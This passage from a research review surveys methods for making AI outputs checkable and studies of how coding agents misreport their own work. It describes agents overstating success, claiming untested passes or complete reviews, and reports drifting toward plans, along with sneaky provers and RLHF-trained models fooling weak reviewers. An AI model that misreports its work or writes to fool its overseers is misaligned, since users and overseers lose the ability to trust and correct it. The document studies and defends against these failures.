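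Lowering the temperature helped in some experiments and hurt in another. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, and Mohamed and colleagues got their most stable translations near zero. But when Belem and colleagues removed the randomness, certainty distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly through overstatement. A low temperature makes a model choose its most likely wording, which preserves the source's meaning if that wording is a close copy but distorts it if the model tends to sound confident. Users can't tell in advance which will happen, so they would have to test the setting on their own documents.

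In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues let four GPT models read and write files and run code, which should have allowed small, exact edits. All four did worse with these tools than without them, by 6 points on average, partly because they often rewrote whole files instead of using code to edit them. The set-up was basic, and the best of the four lost only 3 points, so a better-designed agent might benefit from tools.

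None of these remedies compares the finished rewrite with its source. Belem and colleagues propose generating several versions and having a checker reject any that change the source's level of certainty, but they have not tested this. The checker would have to be better than the judge in their study, which agreed only moderately with human raters, who often disagreed with each other.

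## Experiments on making AI solutions checkable by weaker reviewers

Instructions can reduce the damage a model does when it rewrites a text, but they don't provide a way to tell whether a particular rewrite is sound. Another approach is to train a model on a weaker reviewer's reactions, so that it learns to write what the reviewer can check. The danger is that it will instead learn to write whatever the reviewer accepts. Researchers have mostly tested this approach on school mathematics, where a program can compare each answer with a known one.

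### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family in the ordinary way, rewarding it only for correct answers to grade-school word problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and were eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

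Their remedy is a game between two models. A large prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be right. Instructions assign the prover one of two roles. Both roles aim to write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's should be wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues aim for checkability, which they define by two properties. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for solution z to problem x, where 1 means acceptance and 0 means rejection.

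- Completeness: for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v(x, z) = 1.
- Soundness: whenever any prover of the same kind writes an incorrect solution, v(x, z) = 0.

A reviewer needs to be sound, meaning it rejects every incorrect solution, and it also needs to accept every correct one. Neither requirement is enough alone, because a verifier could meet the first by rejecting everything and the second by accepting everything. Real models only approximate both.

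Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of any earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. They train a new verifier to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They train a new prover against this verifier, in both roles, by reinforcement learning.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the collection and start again.

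For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role. Each solution's reward depends on its final answer and on how far its score exceeds the batch average.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, above-average score | Points above average | Minus those points |
| Wrong answer, above-average score | Minus those points | Points above average |
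| Average or lower score | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover therefore gets no reward for a correct answer if the verifier finds the solution unconvincing. The sneaky prover produces the kinds of mistakes that the next verifier has to learn to catch.

These mistakes became subtler. An early one was 45 + 90 = 110. A later solution calculated how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons when three are enough. Every step after the division follows correctly from the wrong result.

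The verifiers also became harder to fool. In the main experiments, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that, and the solutions were hard to read when it was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. A developer might still have to find a workable size gap for each new pair of models.

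### The test on people

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could also check solutions that a small model can check. They had 75 people judge solutions in 45 seconds each, and collected 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds of training. By the end they did about as well as they had with solutions from the original model, which solved far fewer problems. The game therefore improved accuracy while leaving solutions about as legible as they had been at the start.

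The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People seemed to get worse at spotting the errors in later rounds, but this result comes from a ten-person pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

The weaker reviewers in the main study were also unusual in that they lacked time more than ability, since most adults can solve a grade-school problem in a few minutes. But extra time may not help an AI system's user check a proof or program they could never have written.

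### The accuracy lost for legibility

The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness, according to a later summary in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. The figures describe 2024 models on a single set of easy problems, so they can't show how much accuracy a current model would lose if trained for legibility.

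Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when its solutions must be easy to check, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Trying a problem three ways may help a model find the answer, but it makes the solution tedious to check. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn the result into a readable justification.

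In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a similar tension in models never trained for legibility. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They then gave small models progressively longer opening portions of each trace and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. A trace that skips steps should help the small models less.

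The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for helping the small models. Across all 12, more accurate models tended to be somewhat less helpful (correlation −0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking among the three most accurate models and first for helpfulness. Its traces were also among the longest. Longer traces generally helped more, although length alone did not explain the ranking.

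Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether whole traces were right or wrong. In mathematics, the small models' warnings were more reliable for models whose traces had been more helpful in the first test. In graduate-level science, this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The researchers suggest that a small model can recheck a line of algebra but can't work out an unfamiliar chemistry fact from the trace. If so, writing out every step will help reviewers only where they can test the steps.

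Ordinary training may do little to encourage helpful traces. Developers use reward models to grade outputs during training, and among correct solutions, the scores from three of these models were almost unrelated to how much a trace helped. However, the study was correlational and had no human participants.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee built the arrangement that Kirchner and colleagues had proposed. They first trained a solver only to get the right answers, then kept it fixed. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's text and writes a new solution for the verifier. The translator also has two roles, a faithful one meant to defend the solver's answer and a sneaky one meant to defend a wrong answer.

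For a problem x with correct answer y, let s be the solver's text, τ(s) the faithful translation and τ′(s, y) the sneaky one. The translators are trained to maximise

> R = ½ × average of [ r(v(x, τ(s)), F) + r(v(x, τ′(s, y)), W) ]

Here F is 1 if the faithful translation ends with the solver's answer and 0 otherwise. W is 1 if the sneaky translation ends with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The function r gives a higher reward for doing the assigned job than for failing at it, whatever the verifier's score. Among solutions that do the job, the reward rises with the score. The verifier learns to separate right answers from wrong ones in both kinds of translation.

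Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness, which in the original game required the helpful prover to be right every time. Their version allows the solver to be wrong sometimes but requires the verifier to accept the translator's solution whenever it is correct. They prove that if the verifier commits to its strategy first and the translators respond perfectly, the game's equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

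They tested the method with small, old models, using Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as solver and translator and Qwen2 (1.5 billion) as verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's text after translation | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain together | 22.3% |

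Translation reduced the number of correct answers by about one across the whole test, and the translator's final answer matched the solver's in 99.8% of cases. Separating solving from translating therefore almost eliminated the loss of accuracy.

The 22.3% figure is less informative. It comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the 2024 game, which differed from the original in its models, instructions and parts of its training. They stopped the game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They also acknowledge that the joint model may have done badly because it had no space to reason before writing its solution, so a fairer comparison would provide that space.

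More importantly, they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They published sample solutions and observed that the translator's output generally became shorter and more structured.

One of these samples suggests that a shorter solution can be harder to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that 42 books were borrowed yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, and gave the answer as 168. It left out the addition, 42 + 126, which appeared in both the solver's text and the untrained translator's version. The sneaky translator showed the same two steps and gave the answer as 126. A reviewer has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right, even though the translator was told to avoid logical leaps.

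### What a matching answer proves

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which is a much looser standard than preserving the solution's meaning. They instructed the translator to use "the exact same reasoning", but the reward depended only on the answer. The instructions also included the answer, so a translator could score 99.8% on this measure by copying it beneath any argument.

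Suppose a solver has to simplify 16/64.

- Solver: "Cross out the 6 in the top and the 6 in the bottom. That leaves 1/4."
- Translator: "Divide the top and bottom by 16. That gives 1/4."

This translation would count as perfectly faithful because the answers match, even though the translator has replaced the solver's argument with a different one.

The replacement is harmless if the reviewer only wants to know whether 16/64 equals 1/4. The new argument is a valid proof wherever it came from. Mathematicians likewise often publish a tidier proof than the one they first found.

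The translation is a problem if the reviewer wants to know how the solver reached its answer, for example to decide whether to trust the solver with other fractions. It hides a bad method that the reviewer could have seen in the solver's own text. With that method, the solver would cross out the 3s in 13/34 and get 1/4, when the true value is about 0.38.

Outside mathematics, the reviewer often needs to know the real reason for a decision. If a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but a translator's version gives low income as the reason, both texts still report the same decision. Even a valid proof can't settle whether the refusal was fair unless it shows what the refusal was based on. The original text may not show how the model really decided, but a translator that ignores it removes whatever evidence it contained.

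Another problem is that a translator that keeps the solver's answer must defend a mistake whenever the solver is wrong, which happened on 43% of the test problems. In the idealised game, the faithful translator is then rewarded more for a more convincing defence, just as the sneaky one is. A perfect verifier would reject a wrong solution however convincing it was, but a real reviewer might notice the error in the solver's clumsy version and miss it in the translator's polished one.

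In the experiment, Kim and Lee partly corrected for this by turning the reward for above-average scores into a penalty when the solver was wrong. But below-average scores received an even larger penalty, so training still favoured somewhat plausible defences of wrong answers over implausible ones. The accuracy figures do not measure how convincing those defences were.

Researchers could test fidelity more strictly by planting a wrong step in a solver's text while leaving the final answer correct. A faithful translator would keep the wrong step or point it out, while a translator that only had to match the final answer could replace it.

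*CoTranslator* (2026) tests reasoning traces differently. Its translator makes another model's solution more natural while preserving the conclusion. Under separate instructions, an annotator judges whether a trace derives its answer independently or relies on having seen the answer in advance. Warning signs include substituting the known answer into the problem and jumping to it without support. Kim and Lee's library solution might fail for the second reason. This test is stricter than matching answers, but the translation of 16/64 would still pass, because the annotator judges whether the argument stands on its own, not whether the solver used it.

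Both versions of the game also need known answers. The training program uses them to decide which solutions are correct, and Kim and Lee's sneaky translator is given the right answer so that it can avoid it. Developers most need help with oversight where nobody knows the answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many checkable subjects might also write legibly about other subjects, but they did not test this.

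### Training on a weak reviewer's approval

Without an answer key, a developer might reward whatever the reviewer finds convincing. Kirchner and colleagues tried this as a comparison, rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score. In each round, the prover eventually found ways to score well with wrong answers, and the team stopped training when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. The prover generally took longer to exploit later verifiers. In the flawed pilot study, people became no better at judging the resulting solutions.

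Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people more directly. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval. Reward models trained on people's judgements scored the story answers, while programs were rewarded for passing each problem's two easiest tests. The team chose easy tests because they had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple ones.

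The researchers then asked people to judge work from the models before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each story question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
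| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. Their answers about stories became more consistent and included invented statistics that people found authoritative. Their incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students could no longer follow them and relied on tests they wrote themselves. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

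Wen and colleagues presented this as a consequence of normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found in the code that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. As a result, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly and instead learned to make its answers sound correct.

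Chandna and colleagues reran the story experiment with the general reward model, restoring the missing text, using a newer model and making some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the original model failed to improve, but not all of its other behaviour.

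They did not repeat the study with people or rerun the other two experiments. The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault, because about a third of the problems were cut short. A strict limit on program length may also have encouraged the dense code that confused the students. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training makes models misleading.

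These experiments are better evidence about reviewers who see only a rewrite. A reward model that grades an argument about a story it hasn't read is like a user who approves a work report without seeing the action log. Wen and colleagues defended withholding this information as a deliberate choice, and users of AI agents often do have to judge with that little information. Lang, Foote and colleagues' theory of partly hidden behaviour predicts the same danger. But an agent usually knows what it did, so the experiment would need to be repeated with a model that has the full story and a reviewer who doesn't.

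### Splitting the work into small pieces

A reviewer who can't check a long piece of work might be able to check it in parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues tried this with novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each stage, and the model learned from both. They did not have to read the whole book, which made each training example for a full summary more than 50 times cheaper.

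The method also let anyone who doubted an isolated fact in the final summary trace it back through the stages to the original passage.

Two people read each of 40 books published in 2020 and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7, a score some human summaries also got. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events. They also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because errors accumulated from one stage to the next.

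A scene from *Pride and Prejudice* shows how that can happen. A man asks the heroine for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Evaluators at the next stage checked a summary only against the summaries below it, so they could have approved one that accurately repeated this mistake.

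Splitting the text can also lose a theme that no single passage makes important. If resentment builds up through a hundred small remarks, the summary of each passage may reasonably omit the remark in it, and the final summary will then omit the resentment. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the 2021 scores are out of date, but the weakness remains wherever reviewers check each stage only against the one before it.

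Reviewers may also struggle to judge the steps of an argument separately. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they varied widely in how they rated individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

According to the same paper, small checks justify accepting a claim only if each check has a known chance of exposing an error, however cleverly the model answers. Suppose a conference schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements. An organiser who checks five at random has only a 10% chance of finding the conflict. By contrast, a person can test a claimed product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones. If the product is wrong, each test exposes the error at least half the time, so five tests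 miss it at most about 3% of the time.

More checks also make a correct claim more likely to be rejected. If the reviewer makes a mistake in 2% of checks, and any failed check leads to rejection, five checks will reject a correct claim about 10% of the time. The best number of checks therefore depends on how often the reviewer makes mistakes, which the paper did not measure. In its simulations, one model questioned another, and the answers accepted without revision were more accurate for some tasks and pairs of models but not others.

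A dishonest author can also choose how to split up an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can find the false one. An opponent may know that the argument contains a flaw and still be unable to point to it. The same problem arose in earlier debate experiments, although nobody had designed them to produce it.

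In the proposed solution, the opponent assigns each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to find the flaw. The author then has to show that a particular estimate is too high or too low, and if the author can't, the argument fails. For a program, a reviewer who suspects a bug could ask for tests instead of having to locate the bug.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest opponent can win on average without using much more computation than a dishonest author. An honest author can win only with an argument whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. An argument that rests on several independent tests might meet this condition, while a long series of uncertain steps that must all be correct might not. Their method therefore rejects some correct arguments, because it cannot distinguish them from false arguments that are also sensitive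 to such changes.

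## Field studies of the reports AI agents write about their own work

A developer who gives a coding agent a task often leaves it to work and returns to a short report. The report is a rewrite of the action log, condensed for someone who was not watching. In it, the agent also has to tell the developer whether its own work succeeded.

Researchers can check the agent's report against the log because the agent does not write the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) made this comparison in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, using SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. The collection contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 actions.

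### How much of the log reaches the report

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, and they define omission as the share of actions that no claim matched:

> omission = 1 − (actions that match a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

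Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how much of the log could be reconstructed from the report alone. They gave only the report to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which listed the actions the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. Its lists scored an average of 0.20 against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log.

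Both results depend heavily on length. If a report makes four claims about 59 actions, the matching rule counts at least 93% of the actions as omitted, even if all four claims are true. A reader who listed four actions, all correct, would score 0.13. A claim such as "renamed the function everywhere" might cover 30 edits but counts as one action. The figures show that the reports are very short, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept is unavoidable, but not that they leave out anything a user needs.

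Reports were less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, but only by 1.6 percentage points. That difference is too small for actions missing from a report to serve as a warning of trouble.

### Drift towards the plan

Many agents state a plan before they start. To find out whether reports describe the plan instead of the work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types. For any two sequences, they counted the most steps that both contain in the same order, allowing for other steps in between. Drift compares the report's overlap with the plan to its overlap with the log:

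> drift = (steps shared with the plan − steps shared with the log) ÷ steps in the report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests. If it reports reading, editing and testing, the report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the drift is one third.

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, and 38.7% of reports were closer to the plan than to the log. Drift tended to be higher when the agent departed further from its plan (correlation 0.55).

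Part of that correlation comes from how drift is calculated. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every step that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so only sessions that depart from the plan can have positive drift. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, but that does not remove this constraint. They could measure its effect by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session and checking how much of the correlation remained.

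If the drift is real, it would undermine some developers' habit of reading an agent's plan instead of checking what it did. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from one company. Several treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. If the drift is real, a developer who compares the report with the plan will find that they agree, even if neither matches the log.

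### Claims that the log does not support

A short report can still be accurate, so researchers also have to check the claims it makes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle. A person then judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model labeled 66 of them as supported, and the person labeled 36. They disagreed on 44 claims, and in 37 of those cases the model labeled the claim as supported while the person did not.

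Because this check failed, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. The person's count doesn't give an overall rate either, because the sample contained only claims that were hard to match. The check does show that a model judge can be far too lenient. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another reported creating a pull request (a request to merge changes into a project), though its log contained no such action.

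In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had one researcher compare 435 reports with the records of the work and another verify the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

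Both studies used SWE-chat, so they are not independent evidence. Their similar rates, 35.3% and 37.2%, are not directly comparable, because one is a share of claims and the other a share of reports. Developers chose to make these sessions public, and most ran in Claude Code. Companies with private code and other agents might see different rates.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is larger and overlaps with these studies too, as more than a quarter of its 20,574 sessions came from SWE-chat. It used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate reporting featured in 22.6% of these episodes. This figure is a poor measure of how many reports were inaccurate, because it is a share of complaints and leaves out false claims that nobody noticed.

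Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became rarer overall, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, that share did not grow significantly in either. Some of the overall growth may therefore reflect a shift to command-line agents, which attract more complaints about inaccurate reports, so the trend is weak evidence that agents' reports are becoming less accurate.

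### What admitted errors look like

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues started from Tang's list of complaints and kept cases in which the agent conceded that the complaint was right. They classified 339 claims, some of them in more than one category.

| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Calling a task "Done" when the result went to the wrong place |
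| Misreported observation | 13.3% | Reporting 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Blaming one audio component for silence without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Citing a health check of the old version as proof that the new one works |

Overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody has challenged, because users soon notice that a program still crashes but may never discover that an explanation was wrong.

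The "Done" case shows how a report can mislead even when most of the work behind it was real. A contributor had changed a personal copy of a project and opened a pull request to merge the changes. The agent was supposed to update that pull request. It combined the two versions of the code and ran 225 tests, all of which passed. But it then uploaded the result to the main project instead of the contributor's copy, so the pull request did not change.

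The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried uploading under another name, which changed nothing. It eventually found the mistake, sent the code to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request now contained it. The passing tests could not have revealed the problem because they checked only the code, not where the agent had sent it.

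Dealing with an admitted error took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, but they include finishing the work, some of which would have been necessary even after an honest report. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Yang and colleagues point out that the failing software may have caused some of that dissatisfaction.

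### Harmless cuts and misleading silence

Whether an omission from an agent's report is misleading depends partly on what the user asked for, so reviewers can't judge it from the action log alone. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug rarely needs to know about the 30 files it searched first, but one who asks it to review every file in a payment system needs to know if it skipped any.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a case where what an agent leaves out of its report clearly matters. They gave agents running on 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files for a task could fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers planted defects in the files and instructed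 the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this generous standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model then compared each of these incomplete reviews with the list of unread files and coded it in one of three ways:

- Admission: the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete.
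- Omission: the agent did not disclose the gap but made no explicit claim to have read everything.
- Explicit overclaim: the agent claimed to have read files in full, although it had not opened at least one of them.

Smyth and colleagues count omissions and explicit overclaims together as misleading, which makes 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misleading.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
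|---|---|---|---|
| Every file read | 366 | n/a | 32.4% |
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as those that had read every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed defects even more often, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were hard to find. But a user who reads such an admission knows that someone still has to check the rest.

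The models misled users in different ways. When its review was incomplete, Claude Opus 5 always said something about how much it had read, but in 59% of those cases it falsely claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but in another 66% it didn't disclose that it had left material unread. A checker that looked only for false sentences would miss these omissions and rate Grok as much more honest than a user would.

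These rates do not describe everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks long and scattered the evidence across files. Simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly on Claude Opus models, which may have biased the comparison between companies. Every agent could have completed its review or said that it hadn't, so the experiment is good evidence that capable agents can leave out something important without any pressure to do so.

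In another 1,200 runs, the team either required or prohibited the use of subagents, additional agents that do part of the work and report back. Requiring them led to more complete reviews. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the main agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Among the Claude models, that rate was higher than without subagents. The reviews that stayed incomplete may have been the hardest ones, so this result does not show that delegation makes an agent less honest. Using subagents does add another rewrite, since the main agent may know a subagent's work only from its summary.

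Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, though their experiment did not vary the training. Lang, Foote and colleagues warn on theoretical grounds that this can happen when graders can't see the missing work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. A model trained to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one.

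### People checking an agent's work

Users could catch many of these errors if they checked the work themselves, but the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often relied on shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which would not have helped in the pull request case. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Several were stricter with important code, and one approved every line. Most gave their agents small tasks, so they had less to check than someone who delegates a day's work.

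A better display might make checking easier. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues explored this in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the agent's normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. In one task, participants had the agent calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it used an estimate, and only three participants noticed.

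The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

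For the final study, the team combined the checklist with links to the relevant steps and screenshots, and compared this display with the normal one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong.

| Result | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 out of 7 | 4.71 out of 7 |
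| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 out of 7 | 4.82 out of 7 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the entire gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. Participants did find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the normal display, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the new display, they felt about equally sure in both cases. But this comparison rests on only 11 wrong acceptances with each display, and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

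The checklist's design may explain part of the result. The researchers made it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist accurately reproduced that error as a green tick. A checklist based on independent checks might work better, but this study did not test one.

### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Automatic detectors have the most encouraging results. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which instructs the model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work and look for the kinds of error found in the admitted cases. For comparison, they asked the same model only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

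| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Combined accuracy score (macro-F1) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

The results imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims tested were unfaithful. FaithDetector did much better than the lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, though the two were tested on different samples of claims. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector and their own labels may share errors. The detector also flagged some claims unnecessarily. In one case it objected that an agent had not confirmed that a file existed, though a successful installation normally creates that file.

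Detectors can also prompt an agent to correct itself. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models to predict when a report would falsely imply success. If the predicted risk is high, the system tells the agent to review its record and disclose any failure or substitution. The table shows the share of unfaithful reports with and without this system.

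| Model and instructions | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked to report failures | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, asked to report failures | 37.7% | 14.0% |

Telling the agent to report failures made a large difference by itself, and any user can do that. The rates are high because the researchers built many of the tasks to fail, for example by making a required file unreadable. The main comparison doesn't show how much the classifier contributes, since asking the agent to review every report might work just as well. Larger models and ordinary tasks might give different results.

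Linking claims to evidence is a less tested idea. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that keeps the original records of a session and has another agent draw links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim, follow the links to a file or test result, and open the original record. The links can be wrong too, because a model decides which evidence supports which claim. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a data analysis and a coding task, but these demonstrations can't show whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. In the closest test with people, Grunde-McLaughlin's linked checklist did not help them catch more errors.

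Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome for which the log contains no check. This would expose the agent that reported passing tests without running any. It would miss a subtler case that Yang and colleagues describe, in which an agent tried to fix a plugin that kept freezing. The agent tested the plugin in isolation with a simulated client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and reported that it "should start normally". The plugin froze again as soon as the user tried it. Like the engineers behind the Columbia slide, the agent had applied a real test result to conditions that the test did not cover.

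Yang and colleagues propose that reports state the conditions of each test and what remains unchecked. The agent could have written that the plugin started with a simulated client but had not been tested in a normal start. The user would then know what had worked and what to try next. Yang and colleagues also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because an agent could then score well by reporting almost nothing. They have not tested whether such reports improve users' decisions, and the proposal to mark unchecked outcomes is also untested.

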